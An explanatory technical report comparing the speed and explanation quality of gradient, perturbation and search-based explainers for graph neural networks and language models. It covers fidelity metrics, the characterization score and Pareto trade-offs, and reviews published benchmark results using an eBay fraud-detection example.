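# Speed and explanation quality in gradient, perturbation and search-based explainers for neural networks

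## How explainers score an input, and how their speed and quality are measured

An explainer is a procedure that scores the parts of one input by their importance to a trained neural network's prediction. These parts, called features, may be words in a sentence, patches of an image, or nodes and edges in a graph. A network that classifies a film review as negative outputs a label and a probability, but not which words mattered. An explainer supplies that information afterwards, without altering the network. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) lists fraud detection, drug design and healthcare among the uses where a prediction alone is not enough. Laws such as the EU AI Act also increasingly require transparency from high-risk systems.

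Some explainers need one forward and one backward pass through the network, while others run it hundreds or thousands of times for a single explanation. Researchers disagree about whether the extra computation produces a better explanation, and much of the disagreement stems from how they measure quality and time.

### A flagged transaction and its mask

One example is fraud detection at the online marketplace eBay. For *GraphFramEx*, a framework for comparing explainers, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) worked with the company's risk team to build a graph of purchases. Of its 288,853 nodes, 207,749 are transactions. The rest represent things that transactions can share: buyer accounts, payment tokens (stored stand-ins for a card), email addresses, IP addresses and shipping addresses. An edge joins each transaction to the things it used, so two purchases shipped to the same address connect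 to the same node. Each transaction node has 114 numbers from eBay's risk system, and the other nodes have only zeros. The model labels each transaction legitimate or fraudulent.

Suppose the model flags a transaction T, giving fraud a probability of 0.94. T connects to a payment token, a buyer account, a shipping address and an email address. Two earlier transactions, U and V, used the same token, and a third, W, went to the same address. An explainer's output is a mask, with one importance score per feature. Over the seven edges around T it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

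| Edge | Soft mask | Hard mask, top 3 |
|---|---|---|
| T – payment token | 0.92 | 1 |
| payment token – U | 0.81 | 1 |
| payment token – V | 0.77 | 1 |
| T – buyer account | 0.35 | 0 |
| T – shipping address | 0.20 | 0 |
| shipping address – W | 0.12 | 0 |
| T – email address | 0.05 | 0 |

A fraud analyst would conclude from this that the flag is based on the payment token and the two earlier purchases made with it. The flag makes sense if U and V turned out to be fraudulent, since Amara and colleagues mention a token with a record of proven fraud as a typical warning sign. If they were ordinary purchases, the analyst has a reason to distrust the flag.

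### Graph neural networks and the cost of a pass

The model in this example is a graph neural network, which computes a representation of each node (a vector of numbers) from the node's neighbours. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break one layer of such a network into three steps:

$$m_{ij}^{l} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}, r_{ij}), \qquad M_i^{l} = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l} : j \in \mathcal{N}_i\}), \qquad h_i^{l} = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^{l}, h_i^{l-1})$$

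The layer first computes a message $m_{ij}$ for each pair of neighbours from their representations $h$ in the previous layer and the relation $r_{ij}$ between them. It then pools the messages node $i$ receives from its neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_i$ and combines the result with the node's own previous representation. In a graph convolutional network, one of the standard designs, the message is the neighbour's representation and the pooling is an average. Graph attention networks learn how much weight to give each neighbour.

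Each layer extends a node's reach by one edge. After one layer, T has received only the zeros that its token, account and address nodes carry. The second layer brings in data from U, V and W, which the token and address nodes pooled in the first. The eBay model has two layers, so the features of a node three edges away cannot reach T. Ying and colleagues call the part of the graph within reach the "computation graph", and they build their explainer on the observation that it fully determines the prediction. An explainer for T can therefore ignore nearly all of the eBay graph's 1.2 million edges.

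A forward pass is one run of the model from input to prediction. A backward pass works through the same computation in reverse to produce gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each number in the input. It takes about as much computation as a forward pass, within a small factor, and gives the gradients for every feature at once. Most of the difference in speed between explainers follows from this. A simple gradient explainer needs one forward and one backward pass, however many edges the graph has. Removing T's seven edges one at a time takes eight forward passes, one for the intact graph and one per edge. Trying every possible subset of the seven takes 128, and with 100 edges it would take about $10^{30}$.

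### Three families of explainer

Gradient methods score a feature by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in it. Saliency uses the size of the gradient as the score, while Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

Perturbation methods alter or hide features and score them by how the prediction changes. Occlusion, the simplest, removes one feature at a time, while GNNExplainer learns a soft mask by adjusting it over many rounds.

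Search methods try many subsets of features and return the one with the best score. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) introduced SubgraphX, which looks for a good subgraph using Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates its trials on the branches that have scored well so far.

The boundaries between these groups are a matter of convention. Kakkad and colleagues and Amara and colleagues both count SubgraphX as a perturbation method, but this report separates it because searching over subsets has its own computational demands and its own justification. GNNExplainer is also hard to classify, because it adjusts its mask by gradient descent. Each round requires a forward and a backward pass, and the example in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, a tutorial for the PyTorch Geometric software library, sets 200 rounds. GNNExplainer still belongs with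 the perturbation methods because it uses the gradients only to tune the mask, and it tunes the mask for the prediction on a masked graph.

The choice of explainer depends on access to the model as well as computing time. Gradient methods need the model's internals, so they cannot be used when a company offers its model only through an interface that returns predictions. Occlusion still works in that case because it needs only inputs and outputs.

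### Cutting masks to the same size

A soft mask keeps the scores, usually scaled between 0 and 1, while a hard mask only marks each part of the input as kept or dropped. SubgraphX produces a hard mask directly because its output is a subgraph, but most other explainers produce soft masks. Some explainers score nodes and others score edges, so Amara and colleagues convert node scores to edge scores by giving each edge the average score of the two nodes it joins.

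Two masks must be similar in size to be compared fairly. A mask that keeps all seven edges around T reproduces the prediction perfectly but explains nothing. Size also matters in less extreme cases. *FlowX* (2022), a paper on another graph explainer, notes that explanations with fewer features tend to do worse on both of the standard quality scores, so it compares methods only at similar levels of sparsity (the share of features left out). Otherwise, an explainer that returns large masks by default would have an advantage just because of their size.

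There are three common ways to choose which edges of a mask to keep. Fixing the sparsity keeps a set share of the edges. At 70% sparsity, about 30% remain, which means two edges around T but 300 in a neighbourhood of a thousand edges. A threshold keeps every edge above some score. With a threshold of 0.5, the mask above keeps three edges, but an explainer whose highest score is 0.4 would return nothing, so the explanation's size depends on how each method scales its scores. The top-k rule keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges, regardless of the graph or method. Amara and colleagues prefer top-k for that reason and mostly set $k = 10$, because they consider ten edges enough to be informative and few enough for a person to take in.

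Any particular $k$ is somewhat arbitrary. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. It sets $k$ to the average length of the human-marked evidence in each dataset. It also repeats the measurement on the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results, so that the ranking doesn't depend on a single $k$.

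### Sufficient and necessary explanations

An explanation is sufficient if it yields the original prediction when everything else is removed, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. An explanation can easily have one property without the other.

Suppose a model flags T if either the payment token or the shipping address has a bad history, and both do. The three token edges are sufficient, because they produce the flag by themselves, but they are not necessary, because the address would still produce it without them. The address is also sufficient, so one prediction can have several sufficient explanations. Now suppose a model flags T only if the token has a bad history and the buyer account is suspicious. The token edges are then necessary, because removing them removes the flag, but they are not sufficient, because there is no flag without the account edge. Amara and colleagues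 use the word "characterization" only for an explanation that is both sufficient and necessary.

### Fidelity+ and fidelity−

Fidelity turns these two properties into numbers. Let $G_C$ be the computation graph, $G_S$ the part of it that the explanation keeps, and $G_{C\setminus S}$ what is left after the explanation has gone. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the class that the model predicts for case $i$ from the full graph, with a superscript when the model gets only part of the graph. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ explained predictions,

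$$\mathrm{fid}_+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\,G_{C\setminus S}} = \hat{y}_i\right), \qquad \mathrm{fid}_- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\,G_S} = \hat{y}_i\right)$$

Fidelity+ is the share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed, and a value near 1 means that the explanations are necessary. Fidelity− is the share that change when only the explanation is kept, and a value near 0 means that the explanations are sufficient. For example, if removing the explanation clears 60 of 100 flagged transactions, fidelity+ is 0.60. If the explanation alone preserves the flag for 90 of them, fidelity− is 0.10. Amara and colleagues report $1 - \mathrm{fid}_-$, which would be 0.90 in this example, so that higher is better for both measures.

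These formulas register only a change of class. If removing the three token edges lowers T's fraud probability from 0.94 to 0.55, the model still says fraud and T adds nothing to fidelity+. A second version measures the change in probability instead. Let $p_i(G)$ be the probability that the model, given only the graph $G$, assigns to the class it originally predicted for case $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{fid}_+^{prob} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \big| p_i(G_C) - p_i(G_{C\setminus S}) \big|, \qquad \mathrm{fid}_-^{prob} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \big| p_i(G_C) - p_i(G_S) \big|$$

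In this version, T contributes 0.39. The SubgraphX paper and *FlowX* both omit the vertical bars, so their scores can fall below zero. A negative fidelity− means that the model was on average more confident with the explanation alone than with the whole graph. With the bars, a gain in confidence counts against the explanation as much as an equal loss does.

Studies also differ in how they remove parts of an input. A soft mask removes nothing completely. Under the calculation in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, the edge from T to its token keeps 0.92 of its weight in the explanation and 0.08 in the remainder. The SubgraphX paper leaves the removed nodes in place and sets their features to zero, on the grounds that deleting them would disturb the graph's structure. Two papers that report "fidelity" can therefore have changed the input in rather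 different ways. Zheng et al. raise a separate concern in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, which is that a graph with pieces missing may be unlike anything the model was trained on.

Research on text uses almost the same pair of scores under other names. Writing $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on input $x$, and $r$ for the words in the explanation, DeYoung and colleagues define

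$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness corresponds to the probability version of fidelity+, and sufficiency to the probability version of fidelity−, both without the absolute value. The name "sufficiency" can mislead newcomers because a *low* score indicates a sufficient explanation.

| Score | What the evaluator does | Good direction | Property |
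|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+ (graphs) | removes the explanation | high | necessary |
| Comprehensiveness (text) | removes the explanation | high | necessary |
| Fidelity− (graphs) | keeps only the explanation | low | sufficient |
| Sufficiency (text) | keeps only the explanation | low | sufficient |

All four scores are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They measure plausibility by the explanation's overlap with passages marked by humans. Graph researchers run a similar test on synthetic graphs, planting a small pattern, such as five nodes in the shape of a house, and checking whether the explainer finds it. Amara and colleagues are sceptical of that test because a model may reach the right label by relying on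 something other than the planted pattern, and an explainer that correctly reported this would then score lower. Fidelity does not require a known correct explanation, so it can be used on data like eBay's.

### The characterization score

Two scores make it hard to rank explainers, so Amara and colleagues combine them into a weighted harmonic mean of fidelity+ and $1 - \mathrm{fid}_-$:

$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \mathrm{fid}_-}}, \qquad w_+ + w_- = 1$$

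With equal weights this simplifies to the form in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), twice the product of the two terms divided by their sum. For the 100 transactions above, fidelity+ is 0.60 and $1 - \mathrm{fid}_-$ is 0.90, so the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.90}{0.60 + 0.90} = \frac{1.08}{1.50} = 0.72$$

The plain average would be 0.75, hardly different. Now take an explainer whose masks nearly always reproduce the prediction but almost never change it when removed, with values of 0.99 and 0.10:

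$$\frac{2 \times 0.10 \times 0.99}{0.10 + 0.99} = \frac{0.198}{1.09} \approx 0.18$$

A plain average would give this explainer about 0.55, which would make it seem reasonably good. With equal weights, the harmonic mean is at most twice the smaller of its two terms, so a method cannot make up for failing one test by excelling at the other.

Whether that severity is right depends on the user. Someone who cares mostly about sufficiency could set $w_-$ to 0.8 and $w_+$ to 0.2, which would raise the second explainer's score from 0.18 to about 0.36. The PyTorch Geometric function defaults to 0.5 for each weight, and Amara and colleagues also use equal weights in their experiments.

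The score combines two averages over a whole set of predictions, so 0.72 does not mean that 72% of the explanations are both necessary and sufficient. If 60 of 100 explanations are necessary and 90 are sufficient, the number with both properties could be from 50 to 60. The formula also assumes that both terms lie between 0 and 1, but the signed probability scores can fall outside this range.

### Explaining the prediction or the true label

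So far, the explanations have been of the model's own output. Amara and colleagues distinguish this "model" focus from a "phenomenon" focus, where the user wants to use the model to learn why a case really has its label. If the model wrongly flags a legitimate purchase, a user with a model focus asks which edges produced the flag, while one with a phenomenon focus asks which edges bear on the purchase being legitimate. Ying and colleagues describe much the same choice for GNNExplainer. Fitting the mask to the predicted class shows why the model made its prediction, and fitting it to the true class shows how to make the model give the desired label.

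For the phenomenon focus, the fidelity formulas compare predictions with the true label $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\,G_{C\setminus S}} = y_i\right) \right|$$

Fidelity− has the same form, with $G_S$ in place of $G_{C\setminus S}$. The two versions of the score are equal when the model's prediction is correct, because the true and predicted labels are then the same. When the prediction is wrong, the scores can differ only if there are more than two classes, because a switch from one wrong class to another counts as a change only under the model focus. With two classes, as in fraud detection, any switch away from a wrong answer gives the right one, so a given mask gets the same score under either focus. The focus still matters in that case because it determines which class the explainer works on when it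 builds the mask. The model focus is the natural choice for assessing faithfulness, since a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one.

### Running time, latency, throughput and the Pareto front

The usual measure of speed is the running time per mask. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of graph explainers, measures it as the wall-clock time, in seconds, that an explainer takes to produce one explanation. Wall-clock time depends on the hardware and the code as well as the method. Counting forward and backward passes avoids the dependence on hardware and code, although each pass takes longer through a larger model.

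Latency is the time it takes to get one explanation, and throughput is the number of explanations produced per unit of time. One explainer can have better throughput than another but worse latency. Suppose one explainer processes 64 transactions together and finishes them all after two seconds, while another processes them one at a time, taking a tenth of a second each. The first produces 32 explanations a second against the second's 10, but its latency is twenty times as long. The second would be better for an analyst with a customer on the phone, and the first for a nightly job that explains every transaction flagged that day.

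Comparing explainers on speed and quality together calls for some way to handle trade-offs, and the usual tool is the Pareto front. One explainer dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. The front consists of the explainers that no other dominates. Take four hypothetical ones:

| Explainer | Seconds per mask | Characterization score | On the front? |
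|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.50 | yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.60 | yes |
| C | 2 | 0.55 | no, B is faster and better |
| D | 30 | 0.70 | yes |

A user who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose C. The front does not rank A, B and D, so the choice among them depends on how long the user can wait and how much a tenth of a point in quality matters to them. Which explainers are on the front also depends on the quality score used. If D scored 0.70 because of a high fidelity+ and the user cared only about sufficiency, D might drop off the front and C might return to it.

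## The case for gradient methods

Supporters of gradient methods argue that an explainer does not need to experiment on a model, because the model is a known function and its derivatives already show how much each feature matters. A single backward pass computes all of these derivatives. The speed advantage over occlusion grows with the size of the input. In Cora, a citation network often used as a test graph, each paper has 1,433 features, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. If ten other papers can affect a prediction, the input has 15,763 numbers. Occlusion would need 15,764 passes to score them, while a simple gradient method would still need only two.

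Nerini and colleagues argue that gradient methods use the model's internal weights directly, whereas GNNExplainer and GraphMask (which learns which messages between nodes the model can do without) have to rely on random perturbations, which add noise. This isn't quite right, since GNNExplainer uses gradients too. A more defensible argument is that a gradient method only takes the derivatives at the real input, while GNNExplainer runs an optimisation from a random starting point and may reach a different result each time.

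### Saliency and Input×Gradient

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the predicted class and $x_i$ one feature of the input. Saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied to image classifiers in 2013, scores the feature by the size of the derivative. Input×Gradient multiplies the derivative by the feature's value and keeps the sign:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|, \qquad \text{Input×Gradient}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

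Multiplying the gradient by the input can reverse a ranking of features. For the model $f = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ at $x_1 = 0.1$, $x_2 = 4$, Saliency gives 3 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$, because the output is more sensitive to $x_1$. Input×Gradient gives them 0.3 and 2.0, because $x_2$ contributes most of the output of 2.3. Setting either feature to zero would lower the output by its Input×Gradient score, so here occlusion gives the same scores.

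In a model that isn't linear, the match is only approximate:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) \;\approx\; x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Input×Gradient is a first-order Taylor approximation of the occlusion scores, and it estimates all of them at once with little compute. The estimate is good where the output is roughly linear between $x_i$ and zero, and bad where the output curves or levels off.

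An edge is either present or absent, so it has no value to differentiate. The explainer therefore gives each edge a weight of 1, which multiplies the message travelling along it, and takes the derivative with respect to that weight. Because the weight is 1, Input×Gradient equals the signed gradient, and saliency is the gradient's absolute value. If the edge from transaction T to its buyer account lowers the model's suspicion score, saliency can still rank that edge near the top, while Input×Gradient puts it at the bottom.

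Input×Gradient gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero. The token and address nodes in the eBay graph have only zero-valued features, so those features can never appear in the explanation, although the edges that lead to the nodes can.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017. Instead of taking the gradient only at the real input, the method starts from a baseline $x'$, an input meant to contain no information, and averages the gradient along a path from there to $x$. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, give the general formula for any path. For the usual straight line it becomes

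$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The main attraction is completeness, which means that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline.

Input×Gradient does not guarantee that the attributions sum to the output. For $f = x_1x_2$ with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output is 6, but Input×Gradient gives 6 to each feature, 12 in total, because each feature gets full credit for a product that depends on both. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 3 to each, for a total of 6.

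A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a real network, so it takes the gradient at $m$ points along the path and averages them. Each point costs one forward and one backward pass. For the product above, taking the gradient at the end of each step gives these results:

| Steps $m$ | Score of each feature | Sum (exact value 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 12.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 9.00 |
| 16 | 3.19 | 6.38 |
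| 200 | 3.02 | 6.03 |

With a single step and a zero baseline, the method is identical to Input×Gradient. The gap between the sum and the exact value lets the user check whether $m$ is large enough without extra computation. There is no agreed number of steps. Kim and colleagues use 200 for images, while *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) uses 16 for language models because of limited memory, so the same method needs more than twelve times as many passes in the first paper as in the second.

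The user also has to choose the baseline, and adding more steps cannot fix a bad choice. The baseline for images is usually all black. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, a black pixel then scores zero even if the model recognises the object by its black parts.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which also comes from image classification, works with a late layer of the network instead of the input. At that layer the network holds a vector of numbers, or channels, for each position in the image. Writing $A_{ic}$ for channel $c$ at position $i$ and $n$ for the number of positions, Grad-CAM computes

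$$w_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ic}}, \qquad \text{score}_i = \max\left(0, \sum_c w_c A_{ic}\right)$$

The weight $w_c$ is the average sensitivity of the output to a channel, and a position scores highly if it is strong in the channels that raise the predicted class's score. On a graph, nodes take the place of positions. The backward pass can stop at the chosen layer, so Grad-CAM takes slightly less computation than saliency. However, it gives less detail because it scores whole nodes or coarse image regions. By a late layer, each node's vector also contains information from its neighbours, so a node may score highly because of them.

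| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 1 |
| Input×Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, stopping early |
| Integrated Gradients, $m$ steps | $m$ | $m$ |

### Eight explainers on ten graph tasks

The best recent evidence for gradient methods on graphs is the benchmark that Nerini and colleagues published in July 2026. They used five datasets: Cora, a network of GitHub developers, a synthetic graph with planted house shapes, a graph of films from MovieLens, and a fully synthetic graph. Each dataset supplied one task about nodes and one about edges, for ten tasks in total. Some were classification tasks and others were regression tasks, where the model predicts a number such as a film's average rating. For every task they trained a two-layer graph convolutional network and a two-layer graph attention network, and ran every explainer on the same 100 predictions.

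Six of the eight explainers send a signal backwards from the output: saliency, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard negative gradients on the way back, while LRP divides the output among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the input. The other two explainers are GNNExplainer and GraphMask. The study produced about two million explanations, but running eight explainers once on 100 predictions for each of ten tasks and two models would produce only 16,000. Most of the rest must be repeat runs, which the researchers needed to measure how much an explainer's output varies on the same input.

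They measured quality in two ways. Effective compactness is the number of changes, made in the explainer's order of importance, that it takes to change the prediction. A low number is better, and counting stops at 100. For edges, a change means removing the edge. For features, it means substituting the value from a typical node of another class. Pertinence compares the explainer's order with random orders. If $C_{del}(k)$ is the model's output after $k$ changes in the explainer's order, $C_{rand}(k)$ the output after $k$ changes in a random order, and $K$ the effective compactness, then

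$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big(C_{del}(k) < C_{rand}(k)\big)$$

Pertinence is the average of $p$ over many random orders. Suppose removing T's edges in the explainer's order takes the fraud probability from 0.94 to 0.80, then 0.62, then 0.45. The label changes at the third removal, so the effective compactness is 3. If a random order gives 0.93, 0.60 and 0.58, the explainer's order gives the lower probability after one removal and after three, but not after two, so $p$ is 2/3. A useless ranking should score about 0.5, or somewhat less when there are many ties, because a tie counts as a failure.

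| Explainer | Feature pertinence, node classification | Edge pertinence, node classification | Feature compactness, node classification | Feature pertinence, node regression | Seconds, node regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 35.9 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
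| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 66.8 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 67.9 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 0.53 | 7.89 |

Input×Gradient does at least as well as GNNExplainer in every column, in less than a hundredth of the time. Its lead on features in node classification is only 0.04, which is smaller than the spread Nerini and colleagues report for either method. Its lead on edges is large, and GNNExplainer is barely better there than a random order. GNNExplainer may also take longer than 2.44 seconds in practice, because its output varies from run to run, and Nerini and colleagues advise running such methods several times before relying on the result.

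But a fast gradient method can still explain poorly. Saliency takes the same pass as Input×Gradient but scores 0.61 on features, against 0.94 for Input×Gradient, and only 0.51 on edge classification, which is no better than chance. Much of this is probably because Saliency ignores sign. An explainer that ranks edges by absolute value will remove some early that were holding the prediction back, which raises the output when a good score requires it to fall. Saliency's ranking also varies widely between studies, and it came first in Amara and colleagues' GraphFramEx comparison.

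Integrated Gradients improves very little on Input×Gradient here, and the models' structure may explain why. A two-layer convolutional network with the common ReLU activation is piecewise linear in the node features. If it had no constant terms, doubling every feature would double the output, and the gradient would be the same at every point between a zero baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients would then average identical gradients. Real networks have constant terms, and attention networks behave less simply, but with only two layers the gradient may vary too little along this path for the extra passes to matter.

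Nerini and colleagues say those passes make Integrated Gradients slower by "two orders of magnitude", and elsewhere by 100 times. In their own timings, it takes about 37 to 47 times as long as Input×Gradient: 0.93 seconds against 0.02 in node regression, 0.73 against 0.02 in edge classification and 1.32 against 0.03 in edge regression. These ratios are approximate because the small times are rounded. They also say the slow methods lag by up to four orders of magnitude, but the largest gap in these timings is in edge classification, where GraphMask takes 12.43 seconds, about 620 times as long as Input×Gradient. The recommendation to use Input×Gradient by default still holds, since a gain of 0.01 does not justify waiting 40 times as long.

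The benchmark by Nerini and colleagues included only explainers that had an explicit open-source licence, worked on every type of task, and scored both features and edges. SubgraphX did not qualify, and occlusion was not among the eight explainers tested. The results therefore show that gradients beat two methods that learn masks, but not how they compare with occlusion (the simplest perturbation method) or any search method. Both quality measures also start from the full input and remove parts of it, so they test whether an explanation is necessary but not whether it is sufficient.

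### An earlier verdict against gradients

That last limitation may explain a conflict with older work. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, tested explainers on nine real-world graph datasets and found that gradient methods did poorly on both faithfulness and stability. Their measure of unfaithfulness keeps the explanation and discards the rest:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{u' \in \mathcal{K}} \left\| f(\mathcal{G}_{u'}) - f\big(t(E_u, \mathcal{G}_{u'})\big) \right\|_2$$

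The set $\mathcal{K}$ contains the node $u$ and slightly altered copies of it, $\mathcal{G}_{u'}$ is the graph around one of these, and $t$ applies the explanation $E_u$ as a hard mask. A good explanation should keep the model's output close to the original for both the node and its near copies. This tests sufficiency, so an explainer that does well at deletion could easily fail it. It is also unclear how well the test separates good explainers from bad ones, because Agarwal and colleagues found that randomly chosen edges did as well as established explainers, and sometimes better.

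The two studies also mean different things by stability. For Nerini and colleagues it is agreement between repeated runs on the same input, and any method without randomness gets a perfect 1.00. Agarwal and colleagues alter the input slightly and measure how far the explanation moves. They prove that for saliency-style gradients this movement is at most a constant times the change in the node's features:

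$$\|\nabla_{x_{u'}} f - \nabla_{x_u} f\|_p \le \gamma\,\|x_{u'} - x_u\|_p$$

The constant $\gamma$ grows with the size of the network's weights, so on a model with large weights, gradient explanations can differ sharply between similar inputs, even though repeated runs on the same input give the same result. If the model's behaviour really does change sharply between two similar inputs, a faithful explanation should change too, but that won't much help a fraud analyst who sees two near-identical purchases flagged for different reasons.

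### Timings and scores on language models

Gradients have a larger speed advantage on language models, because a text can have hundreds of words and each pass through the model takes a lot of computation. Huang and Chan compared explainers on the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and timed them on film reviews from the IMDb dataset. The slowest was Value Zeroing, a perturbation method that blanks out one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and records the effect. On Llama, saliency took 0.63 seconds per review, Integrated Gradients with 16 steps took 6.45, and Value Zeroing took 45.2. Integrated Gradients took only about ten times as long as saliency despite its 16 steps, probably because the software ran eight steps at once.

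Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, is similar to Grad-CAM. It multiplies each channel's gradient by the channel's value at each token and by a weight derived from the model's attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens. It took 0.32 seconds, almost the same time as reading off the attention weights without computing gradients.

To measure faithfulness, they blank out tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the explainer's scores, and record how far the model's predicted probabilities move. One score keeps the important tokens and the other removes them, and for both a higher number is better. Explainers that give high scores to many tokens would otherwise keep more of the text, so Huang and Chan rescale the scores until every explainer keeps the same expected share, and then repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B,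 the model they timed:

| Explainer | Seconds per review | Keeping, IMDb | Removing, IMDb | Keeping, five datasets | Removing, five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 | 0.603 | 0.433 | 0.493 | 0.768 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.590 | 0.437 | 0.487 | 0.919 |
| Saliency | 0.63 | 0.568 | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.878 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.63 | 0.570 | 0.402 | 0.504 | 0.878 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.45 | 0.585 | 0.410 | 0.504 | 0.864 |
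| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 0.592 | 0.420 | 0.495 | 0.766 |
| Random scores | – | 0.551 | 0.412 | 0.427 | 0.779 |

Averaged over five datasets, saliency beats Value Zeroing on both scores in about one seventieth of the time, and Value Zeroing does worse than random scores at removal. Saliency's lead depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where its removal score reaches above 2 and Value Zeroing's reaches only 1.56. On the other four datasets, no explainer has a removal score above 0.82. Without BoolQ, the removal averages are about 0.57 for Value Zeroing, 0.54 for saliency and 0.50 for random scores.

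On the IMDb reviews, which the timings come from, Value Zeroing takes 72 times as long as saliency but scores only about 0.02 higher on each measure, and the two fastest explainers do as well or better. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients fall between saliency and Value Zeroing in both time and score. Saliency, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients all fall slightly below random scores at removal. Grad-ELLM's figures are slightly inflated because Huang and Chan used these same scores to choose how many layers it draws on for each dataset and model.

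Saliency also scores close to random at removal on other models. On Mistral-7B it scores 0.490 against 0.499 for random scores, and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, for which Huang and Chan give no timings, it scores 0.385 against 0.377. Saliency is well ahead of random at keeping on both models. Huang and Chan also ran a harsher test on Llama, deleting tokens outright in order of importance and counting how often the predicted label changed. Value Zeroing scored 0.324, clearly ahead of saliency at 0.234 and a random order at 0.249, though it has a natural advantage in that test because it builds its scores by blanking tokens. Still, the text results support gradients mainly for their speed. The slow method's lead is small or absent on most scores, but the results don't show that gradients reliably find the words that matter.

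### What extra steps buy

Gradient methods can also take more time, and the best evidence on whether this improves their explanations comes from image classifiers. Kim and colleagues compared ten gradient methods on three image datasets and three networks. Their main score, DiffID, is the model's average confidence as pixels are added in order of importance, minus its average confidence as they are removed in the same order, so higher is better. Integrated Gradients with 200 steps beat Input×Gradient in all nine combinations of dataset and network. On the large ImageNet dataset with the ResNet18 network, it scored 0.159 against 0.104. The extra passes therefore help on deep image networks, unlike on the two-layer graph networks.

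The path matters more than this, though. On a straight line from a black image, every detail of the picture brightens at the same rate, and the method collects erratic gradients from fine texture before any object is recognisable. Spectral Integrated Gradients, a variant by Kim and colleagues, splits the picture into components with a singular value decomposition and adds the largest first, so broad shapes appear before texture. With the same 200 steps, it raised the score from 0.159 to 0.342 and the time per image from 1.05 to 1.21 seconds.

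SAMP, which searches for a good path, took about 2,040 steps and 12 seconds per image, and scored 0.288. It beat the spectral variant in only one of the nine combinations, a flower dataset with ResNet18, by 0.275 to 0.253. In the other eight, it used ten times the computation and produced a worse explanation. Because this comparison is between different methods, it doesn't show how adding steps affects the quality of any one method. In principle, more steps bring Integrated Gradients closer to the exact integral, but once the error is small, adding steps no longer helps, because the integral itself depends on the path and the baseline.

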